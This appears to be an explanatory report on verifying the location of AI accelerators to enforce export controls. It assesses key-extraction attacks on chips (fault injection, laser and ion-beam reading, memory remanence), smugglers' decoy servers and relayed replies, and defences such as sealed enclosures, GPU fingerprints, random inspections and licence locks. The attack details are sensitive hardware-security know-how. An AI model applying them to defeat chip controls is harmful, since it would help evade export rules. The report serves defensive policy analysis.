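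The Berlin team ran its experiments on microcontrollers with large features, including one made on a 180 nm process. An SRAM cell on a process like the H100's can cover about 0.02 square micrometres, less than a tenth of the area of an antifuse cell in the RP2350. A PUF on a modern accelerator would therefore probably be harder to read with a laser than the chips in these experiments. It would also make the most likely laboratory attack, reading the fuses of a dead chip, much less useful.

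Another attack from 2013 is more worrying for location checks because the chip still works afterwards. SRAM cells keep some of their old contents after a brief loss of power. *On the Effectiveness of the Remanence Decay Side-Channel to Clone Memory-based PUFs* shows how to use this effect to work out the start-up pattern when a PUF shares its memory with ordinary programs. A designer can prevent this by giving the PUF its own cells, which no program can write to.

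### How laboratories measure resistance

FIPS 140-3 defines four levels of protection. Level 1 requires little more than production-quality parts. Level 2, which the H100 meets, also requires that tampering leave evidence. Level 3 requires a strong enclosure or hard coating, and a product with removable covers must erase its unprotected secrets when someone opens a cover. Level 4 requires protection against penetration from any direction, abnormal voltages and temperatures, and fault injection. Petrie and Aarne found four Level 4 devices on sale, made by IBM and Private Machines. Nobody has publicly broken any of them, although researchers have broken an older IBM device.

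Common Criteria evaluations of smart cards measure an attacker's effort more directly. The laboratory attacks the card itself and gives each successful attack points for the effort it took. The points depend on factors such as time, expertise, equipment and samples, much the same as in ENISA's guidance. The laboratory scores developing the attack separately from repeating it on another card. These two scores correspond roughly to F, the fixed cost in the earlier break-even formula, and c, the cost per chip.

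A card can earn the highest rating, AVA\_VAN.5, only if no practical attack on it scores below 31 points. By a rough count, the ion-beam attack on the RP2350 would score in the twenties, so a smart card with the same weakness should fail. The rating means that specialists with access to the design looked for an attack scoring below 31 and did not find one. They can miss weaknesses, as they did with the one behind EUCLEAK.

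An accelerator could also be much more expensive to attack than a smart card with the same score, because the points do not translate directly into money. A hundred samples of a smart card might cost a few hundred dollars, while a hundred H100s would cost $3 million at the price assumed earlier. The accelerator would also be more expensive to test.

Nvidia would have to give the laboratory its design files, the security processor's firmware and enough chips to destroy in testing. The laboratory might also have to adapt its methods, because much of the research on tampering concerns low-power smart cards and microcontrollers (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*). AI chips use hundreds of watts, run at gigahertz speeds and combine several pieces of silicon in one package. If chip designers will not cooperate, researchers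 could start with field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs).

If the maker confined the key to a small block with its own memory and a narrow connection to the rest of the chip, the laboratory could test only that block instead of the whole GPU. Qualcomm set a precedent in 2019, when it obtained a smart-card-level certificate for a security block inside its Snapdragon 855 phone processor. But a certificate for one accelerator would not cover the next, so makers would have to repeat the work for every generation. CNAS recommends that NIST and the industry develop security standards specifically for AI hardware, which would at least give makers a common target.

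### Would a separate security chip be better?

A maker could instead put the key in a separate chip that already has the highest smart-card rating. Such chips cost a few dollars, generate little heat and can stay the same from one GPU generation to the next, so laboratories can test them thoroughly. But the owner could leave the security chip in Johor and send the GPU to Shenzhen. The security chips in Google's and Amazon's servers have the same weakness.

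Requiring both chips to sign each reply would not solve this. The smuggler would leave the security chip in Johor and copy only the GPU's key, so the system would be no more secure than the GPU.

The GPU must not work without its own security chip. O'Gara and colleagues describe component pairing, in which parts compare identifiers and stop working if the combination has changed. An owner could copy a plain identifier, so the pairing should use signatures. The GPU could permanently store the security chip's public key, send the chip a random number to sign from time to time, and keep running only if it gets back a valid signature.

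The owner could forward these messages over the internet, so the GPU also needs to limit how far away the security chip can be. If the GPU required a reply within 5 ms, the security chip could be at most 750 km away even over a radio link, so a GPU in Shenzhen could not use one in Johor. But a cheap security chip can take tens of milliseconds to sign, so the GPU should not time the signature itself. It could instead time a rapid exchange of single bits, the method distance-bounding researchers prefer, and have the security chip sign a record of the exchange afterwards. A limit of about a microsecond per bit could even confine the two chips to the same building.

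With this arrangement the GPU needs no secret, because it only times the bits and checks the signature. An attacker would have to extract the key from the certified chip or make the GPU skip the check, perhaps with altered firmware or a voltage fault. Skipping the check could be easier, as the voltage attack on AMD's processors suggests, and a single firmware flaw could disable the check on every GPU of a model. The GPU would also need a trustworthy clock, like the lock described earlier in which the chip does the timing. Pairing therefore makes security depend less on keeping a secret and more on protecting the GPU against tampering.

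### Sealing everything in one enclosure

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) would put the accelerator and its security processor in one sealed enclosure, which would protect a key used for location checks. Petrie and Aarne developed the technical options for ARIA, a British government research agency. FlexHEG is mainly meant to let AI developers prove that they are following rules about how they use their chips, such as limits on the size of a training run. The security processor, which Petrie and Aarne call the guarantee processor, would check the rules.

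According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), the enclosure would erase the secrets inside, including the private signing key, if someone tried to open it. The smuggler would then have no key to use in a decoy, but might still have a working GPU, so the response to tampering could also disable the chip permanently. Petrie and Aarne's options for doing this include a damaging voltage surge, many antifuses spread through the chip, and nanothermite, a material that burns hot enough to destroy the circuits.

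The enclosure could detect an intrusion by measuring the electrical properties of a conductor that winds around its walls, or by sending radio waves through the interior and checking how they reflect. These sensors need a battery because an attacker could otherwise disconnect the power first. The enclosure also has to be able to erase the key quickly. A key stored in ordinary fuses would survive if the enclosure's response to an intrusion failed, so it would be safer to encrypt that key with a second key held in battery-powered memory.

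The walls could serve as a PUF. Each enclosure has slightly different electrical properties, and the chip would derive the second key from them. Drilling a hole would change the measurements and make the key unrecoverable, even with no battery. An SRAM PUF does not protect the rest of the chip in this way. Deriving a key from the walls might take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks on a running chip. O’Gara and colleagues therefore suggest that the same circuits switch to continuous monitoring once the chip has started.

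Cooling is a major difficulty. An Nvidia B200 can produce 1,200 watts of heat, and the enclosure has to release it without giving an attacker a way in. A barrier between the chip and its cooler would have to be very thin and conduct heat well. If the cooler were inside the enclosure, air could pass through a metal-coated foam that blocks any straight path, or a sealed loop of liquid could carry heat to the enclosure wall and transfer it there.

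False alarms could also be expensive. If each enclosure wrongly destroyed its GPU once in 100 years on average, a data centre with 10,000 GPUs would lose about 100 a year, worth $3 million at $30,000 each. Larger enclosures, holding a tray or a whole rack, are easier to design, but one failed part could force the owner to open or replace the whole enclosure. An attacker who defeated one would also reach many GPUs.

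Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best enclosures available today, and that the cost per device is hard to estimate. A smuggler with 10,000 sealed GPUs would still have to get into each enclosure without triggering it, so the defender is much better off than if the smuggler had 10,000 bare chips and a $42 voltage-glitching kit.

### How soon could these protections arrive?

| Route | What it could add | Attacks it addresses | Main limitation |
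|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware update | Limits on signing, masking where firmware does the signing, refusal of old firmware | Some side channels, known firmware flaws | Cannot change the permanent start-up code or the way fuses store the key |
| New board or enclosure | Separate security chip, tamper-evident seals, enclosure that erases secrets | Probing, lasers, physical access for fault injection | Owners may be able to separate added parts from the GPU |
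| New silicon | PUF, masked signing circuits, detectors, shields, split keys | Fuse reading, side channels, faults, probing | Takes years and does nothing for chips already sold |

Changing the firmware is quickest, but the maker must sign the new version, and it relies on the chip's existing hardware security. Changes to boards and enclosures could come next. Petrie and Aarne set 2027 as their target for large-scale use of FlexHEG because companies planned to build many data centres between 2025 and 2030. No accelerator maker seems to have announced a product with such an enclosure. Tamper-evident seals and cameras would be simpler, but they only help if inspectors visit.

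Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding the changes to all leading new chip designs would take one to four years. Older chips would then remain useful for the most advanced AI work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If makers began at the end of 2026, protected chips would replace the older ones in that work between about September 2030 and late 2034. A smuggler could still use the older chips after that for less demanding work.

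Regular redesigns also make extraction less profitable. O'Gara and colleagues note that if chipmakers fix known weaknesses in each generation, attackers have to start again about every two years. A smuggler would then have to pay the fixed cost of developing an extraction method for each new model.

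## Can a copied key be detected or made useless?

A landmark usually cannot detect a copied key from the replies it receives, because a smuggler can make sure only the decoy answers. Regulators have a better chance if they demand something a cheap server cannot provide, or send somebody to look at the chip.

### When two devices answer with one key

The simplest test is to look for a key that seems to be in two places at once, as it would if the decoy in Johor and the chip in Shenzhen both answered the landmarks.

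A copied key is easier to detect if the key changes with each use. Suppose the chip and the landmark share a secret number K, and after every check both replace it with a hash of K and the latest challenge. If a thief's copy answers Monday's check, the copy and the landmark update K but the real chip does not. When the real chip answers Tuesday's check with the old K, the mismatch shows that the key was copied.

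Neither method works against a smuggler who owns the chip and blocks its traffic before the decoy starts to answer. The decoy then receives every challenge and makes every update. The chip in Shenzhen misses those updates, but it no longer has to answer challenges.

Checking for duplicate keys and changing keys with use both help when the real chip keeps answering location checks. Suppose a thief steals key provisioning records from the factory and uses the keys of chips that belong to honest companies. Those companies' chips keep answering checks, so two sources are soon using each stolen key. If the keys changed with use, the factory's copies would be out of date after each chip's first check.

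Keys that change over time also need memory that the chip can update, and fuses can't be rewritten. But a chip could keep a count by blowing a new fuse for each event. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025), which describes a design for locking chips, estimates that about 2,000 one-time programmable bits, such as fuses, would be enough to count one event a day for five years.

### What revocation costs honest owners

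Once the maker knows that somebody has copied a key, it can revoke the key by publicly declaring that nobody should trust it. Mobile networks do something similar with stolen phones. As Brass and Aarne explain in their IAPS report, every phone has a unique identification number, and networks refuse to connect phones whose numbers are on a blocklist.

Blocklisting a stolen phone works because the phone is not much use without a network. An AI chip in Shenzhen can train a model without contacting a landmark, so revoking its key stops the decoy from passing location checks but doesn't stop the chip from working, unless the chip needs licences to run. The maker also has to know which key to revoke, and it has no reason to suspect a key if the decoy using it passes every check.

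Revocation matters more when somebody publishes a way to extract keys from any chip of a given model. The maker then has to treat every key of that model as possibly stolen, and much of the burden falls on honest owners. Intel has faced this problem with SGX.

Intel could replace SGX's attestation keys. Anati (2016), an Intel engineer, explained in slides that each processor uses a permanent key to prove its identity to Intel's server, which then registers a new attestation key. After the SGAxe attack in 2020, Intel planned to invalidate all the attestation keys it had signed until then, according to The Hacker News (2020).

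A recovery like this requires work from everyone who uses the processors. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* tells all parties to install the updates, and a server without them can start to fail attestation even if nobody has attacked it. Intel warns that immediate enforcement could deny service to a large percentage of a customer's users, so it recommends grace periods, but verifiers may keep accepting stolen keys during that time.

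The delays can be long. Intel intended to enforce one set of updates on its live service from 19 July 2022, but postponed this after problems with the updates on some products. Its new goal was to enforce them by 18 April 2023, nine months later. Mistakes can also add to owners' work. In *Trusted Computing Base Recovery 19 Update*, Intel forum moderator Scott_R_Intel explained that Intel's service had wrongly required some owners to update their computer's start-up firmware, when an easier update through the operating system should have been enough.

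*How Stuff Gets eXposed*, a study of SGX's update process, examined the SECRET blockchain and the film player PowerDVD, both of which relied on SGX. Neither vendor met its security goals, probably because updates took so long to reach users.

Intel could issue new attestation keys after SGAxe because each processor still had a secret, permanent key it could use to request one. If someone copied a GPU's device identity key, new attestation keys would not help, because the thief could certify new ones too.

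If a cheap extraction method worked on every H100, Nvidia could either revoke the keys of all H100s or keep accepting keys that might be copies. Revoking them all would leave an honest company with 100,000 H100s, worth $3 billion at the price assumed earlier, unable to prove where any of its chips were. The chips would also stop working if they needed licences that depended on this proof.

### Recognising the GPU instead of its key

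Tee and Happel would have the landmark identify a GPU by its fingerprint, a pattern of behaviour that differs between chips of the same model. A copied key would then be no use to a decoy. Their fingerprint comes from a race between the GPU's processing units, of which an H200 has 132:

1. The landmark sends a random number, the seed. It determines which thread (a small strand of the program) competes in each processing unit, and how long that thread waits first.
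2. After waiting, each thread reads a shared counter and adds one to it. The number it reads shows its place in the queue.
3. The GPU repeats this over many rounds and returns all the numbers. Tiny manufacturing differences affect who gets to the counter first, so another H200 with the same seed returns a different pattern.

Before selling each GPU, the maker would run this program on it with many different seeds and record the results. The landmark would later send one of those seeds and compare the reply with the record. It should use each seed only once, because a decoy could store an old answer.

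Tee and Happel tested the program on 24 H200s rented through a cloud marketplace. They ran each of two seeds ten times on every GPU, for a total of 480 runs. They treated eight of each set of ten as the maker's records and the other two as replies to a landmark. They matched each reply to the record with the smallest total difference between the numbers.

The closest record came from the right GPU 98.8% of the time (95% confidence interval: 97.3% to 99.5%). Most of a GPU's runs resembled one another, but occasionally one was quite different. When Tee and Happel used the better match from two runs, they identified the right GPU every time (95% confidence interval: 98.5% to 100%). In a separate test with eight GPUs and 16 seeds, different seeds produced clearly different fingerprints.

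This is a good result for a first test, but Tee and Happel acknowledge that it leaves a lot open.

**Scale.** A registry might contain a million GPUs instead of 24. Even with paired runs, the confidence interval allows an error rate of 1.5%, which would be 150 false alarms each time a landmark checked an honest data centre with 10,000 GPUs. The maker would also need many more seeds, since daily checks for five years would use 1,825. Recording eight runs of each would take almost 12 hours per GPU. The records would be a class-wide secret, because anyone who stole them could answer the landmark from an ordinary server.

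**Stability.** Tee and Happel have not shown that a fingerprint survives shipping, restarts, temperature changes or years of use. Evidence from other GPUs is somewhat encouraging. In *DRAWNAPART*, Laor, Mehanna and colleagues (2022) timed GPUs' processing units through web browsers on more than 2,500 volunteers' devices over several months. Adding these timings to an existing browser-tracking method increased the median time it could follow a device by up to 67%. But this improvement doesn't show that the timings are accurate enough for an export-control check.

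*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) measured how long each processing unit took to reach different parts of memory. On one gaming GPU, the pattern hardly changed during six hours at full load. The method also distinguished that GPU from a workstation model without error, but the two products have different numbers of processing units, so this does not show that it can distinguish two chips of the same model.

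Their method is also easier to fool. The pattern does not depend on a fresh seed, so an owner could record it once and have a server repeat it. Alpay and Alpay placed a rented B200 within 44 km of its claimed data centre, but they timed a network connection to the host, and a smuggler could leave the host behind when moving the chip. They describe the method as suitable for cooperative hosts, not as tamper-proof.

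**Simulation.** A fingerprint is secure only if nobody can work it out without the GPU. Computing the answers to every 32-bit seed in advance would take one GPU almost 400 years. But an owner could run Tee and Happel's program nearly 900,000 times in a month and train a model to predict the answers to new seeds. Tee and Happel have not tested their fingerprint against this attack. They suggest developing many different programs, so that an attacker who can imitate the known ones might still fail on a new one. The maker would also have to record each GPU's answers to those programs before selling it.

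### Why 2.9 seconds is too long

Even with a perfect fingerprint, variation in run time would make the location estimate imprecise. A run takes about 2.9 seconds, so if legitimate runs vary by 1%, the timing is uncertain by 29 ms. That corresponds to about 2,900 km, more than the distance from Singapore to Shenzhen. An owner could also gain about 29 ms by running the GPU 1% faster than normal.

The landmark would need to predict the running time to within about one part in 2,900 to reduce the uncertainty to 100 km. Tee and Happel discuss inconsistent running times and faster clock speeds as risks, but do not report how much their runs varied.

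Timing a signature and accepting the fingerprint later would not help, because the decoy could sign while the GPU in Shenzhen supplied the fingerprint.

Splitting the run into 100 short pieces might help, if the landmark sent the seed for each piece only after receiving the previous answer. A GPU in Shenzhen would need at least 24 ms more per exchange than one in Johor, or 2.4 seconds in total, which is more than a 1% variation could hide. Nobody seems to have tested whether such short pieces still contain enough information to identify a GPU.

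### Tasks that only an accelerator can finish in time

A landmark could also test whether there is a powerful accelerator in Johor, without trying to identify it. The landmark would send a random number and request the result of a large calculation that depended on it. An H100 can do roughly 1,000 trillion low-precision operations a second. If an ordinary server can do 5 trillion, a calculation that takes the H100 5 ms would take the server one second.

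The smuggler would then have to leave a comparable accelerator in Johor for every chip sent to Shenzhen. This removes most of the gain, because the smuggler could have sent the accelerator left behind. The task should again consist of many short exchanges, because with one long calculation the chip in Shenzhen could do the work itself, and the normal variation in computing time could hide the signal's extra travel time.

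Published designs address parts of this problem. *SAGE* (2022) has an Nvidia GPU compute a checksum over the program that checks it. A trusted verifier judges the answer and how long it took, because tampering should make the answer wrong or noticeably late. SAGE was designed to prove that a GPU is running unaltered code, and it was tested on the Ampere generation, which preceded Hopper. It relies on nobody finding a faster way to compute the checksum, and a faster GPU might return the right answer on time despite tampering.

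*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) suggests a puzzle that only a large number of chips in one place could finish in time. Finishing it in time would show that the owner had not resold the chips or spread them around. The idea is a topic for research, and the details matter because an owner could cheat in several ways.

One accelerator could take the tests for many chips if the landmark tested them one at a time. At ten seconds per test, a single H100 could take 8,640 tests a day. The landmark would have to test all the company's chips at once, along with those in every other nearby data centre, since two companies could otherwise share GPUs. A ten-second test of 10,000 GPUs uses about 28 GPU-hours, which would cost $83 at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, though the interruption might bother owners more than the cost.

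The smuggler could also rent GPUs in Johor for the test. If the landmark announced the test time in advance, renting 10,000 GPUs for an hour would cost $30,000, compared with the $300 million value of the diverted chips. If the test could come at any moment, the smuggler would have to rent the GPUs all year, at about $26,000 each.

Cheaper hardware is harder to rule out. Suppose a $3,000 gaming card has a fifth of an H100's speed and the work is easy to divide among cards. Five cards would cost $15,000, which cancels the smuggler's whole gain per chip in the earlier break-even example. If two cards were enough, the smuggler would still profit. The task would have to rely on something cheap cards lack, such as the H100's large, fast memory, and its designers would have to update it as cheap cards improved.

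### Inspecting a random sample

An inspector in the data centre can discover in minutes that a server contains no working H100. Nobody could visit every chip, but a random sample is enough to detect large-scale cheating.

If 5% of the registered chips are decoys, the chance that 60 randomly chosen chips are all genuine is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. Checking 60 chips therefore has about a 95% chance of finding at least one decoy. The total number of chips makes almost no difference, provided it is much larger than the sample.

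In general, if a fraction f of the chips are decoys, the number of checks needed to find at least one with probability p is

n = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − f)

| Share of chips that are decoys | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) applied this formula worldwide. If smugglers had taken 10,000 of 1 million controlled chips, 229 inspections would have a 90% chance of finding at least one missing chip. Repeating this every six months would take about 460 inspections a year. CNAS estimated that a full programme would cost around $11 million a year, mostly for staff in 30 offices. With 10 million chips, the programme would need about 5,000 inspections but cost only about $1 million more.

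The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls, made about 1,000 end-use checks of all kinds in 2021. Inspections on this scale would therefore add a lot to its work, but they would not be impossible.

Smuggling may also be easier to find than CNAS assumed in 2023, because more chips may be missing. Between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips may have reached China in 2024, according to CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National* (2025). If 100,000 were missing from a stock of 5 million, 114 inspections would give a 90% chance of finding at least one missing chip.

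Inspectors can do better by checking a few chips from every buyer. A shell company that has sent all its chips abroad fails the first check. If it has sent half of them, it has a 50% chance of passing one check but less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing ten.

### Could a decoy fool the inspector?

Smugglers can prepare for visits too. In March 2026, the Justice Department announced charges against three men over servers sold to a company in Southeast Asia (*Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*). Prosecutors allege that after the real servers had gone to China, the men filled warehouses with thousands of dummies to deceive the manufacturer's auditors. Before a Commerce Department inspection, one of the men and a broker allegedly used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the dummies. The court has not yet ruled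 on the allegations.

IAPS suggests screening by serial number first, then having a powered-on chip sign a message to confirm its identity. That would expose an empty dummy, but not one containing a small computer with the copied key. The inspector should therefore disconnect the server from every network, so that it cannot relay the task to Shenzhen, and run a demanding task on it. Tee and Happel's fingerprint would work better here than over the internet, because an inspector standing beside the server does not need to infer its location from a 2.9-second run.

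A cheaper alternative is IAPS's proposal that BIS choose chips at random and give their owners 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby American embassy or trade office. Data centres already replace faulty GPUs. In one group of 1,056 A100s and H100s, technicians replaced about 0.45% a year. CNAS's sampling rate of one chip in 2,000 would add only 0.05 percentage points.

The short deadline is meant to show that the chip was already in the country. Meeting it is weak evidence in Johor, because a flight from Shenzhen to neighbouring Singapore takes about four hours. If one chip in 2,000 is requested each year, a smuggler with 10,000 chips would receive only about five requests a year and could afford to send a courier with each requested chip. Unannounced visits do not leave time to bring a chip in.

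### What registries add

Inspectors need a list of the chips that should be at each site. BIS already has export filings, but IAPS points out that these record total shipments, not what is in a building today. CNAS proposes a central registry of owners, who would have to report when they resell, lose or destroy a chip.

Inspectors can draw samples from a registry. A registry also exposes keys that a thief has certified with a stolen certificate authority key, and it makes some other kinds of cheating harder. A smuggler could not reuse the key of a chip that its owner had reported as scrapped, and two companies could not both claim the same chip. Brass and Aarne add that a smuggler who fakes a chip's location by altering delays would need a chip registered fairly close to where it really is.

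None of this exposes the decoy in Johor, because it has the right key and the registry lists the chip under the right owner and address. Only an inspection, or a test the decoy cannot pass, would show that the entry is false. A registry that covered resales abroad would also need cooperation from foreign governments and companies, which may be least willing to help where smuggling is most common.

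### Locks with no secret inside

Petrie's off-switch controls whether a chip runs without requiring the chip to prove its identity. He would spread thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, through the chip. Each would control a simple but essential operation, such as sending data in the right direction.

1. When the chip starts, each block has an allowance of zero and refuses to do its operation.
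2. The block generates a random number, which the owner sends to the authority that issues licences.
3. The authority signs a licence for that number with its own private key.
4. The block checks the signature with the authority's public key, which is built into the circuit, and increases its allowance.
5. Every operation reduces the allowance. When it reaches zero, the block stops working until it gets another licence.

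The chip holds only a public key, so an attacker who opened it would find no private key to copy. The attacker would have to disable the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. If a voltage fault disabled 99% of 10,000 blocks, the remaining 100 or so could still spoil the calculation. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of a chip like the H100, but manufacturers could only build them into new chips.

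A flaw shared by every block could still compromise them all, so Petrie suggests mixing several designs. Some would contain secrets, in case quantum computers break today's public-key signatures. Each block's secret would be different, so an attacker would have to extract thousands from every chip.

The authority's private key would be a class-wide secret, since anyone who stole it could license every chip. But the authority can keep its key in a guarded building, while a smuggler can take a chip, with the key inside it, to a laboratory. Petrie also suggests requiring several organisations to approve each licence and using different keys for different batches of chips.

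With this lock, the authority cannot determine which chip a licence request is for, or where that chip is. The number in step 2 is random, so a company can forward it from Shenzhen, as in the earlier licence example. Adding a serial number would not help, because a chip without a private key cannot prove that the serial number is its own.

The authority can still limit the number of licences. If it issues enough for 10,000 chips, the company can run only 10,000, wherever they are. If inspectors then find decoys in Johor, the authority can refuse further licences, and the chips in Shenzhen will stop when their allowance runs out. Without the lock, those chips would keep running even after inspectors found the decoys.

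*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that an international regulator might not need to locate chips if it could govern them remotely through licences. That could work for a treaty about how countries use their chips, but not for an export control that forbids the chips from being in China.

The lock described earlier, in which the chip times a landmark's signed reply, could enforce location limits without a private key on the chip. The chip could not prove its location to anyone, but it would not run in Shenzhen. A smuggler would then attack the clock or the checking circuit instead of trying to extract a key.
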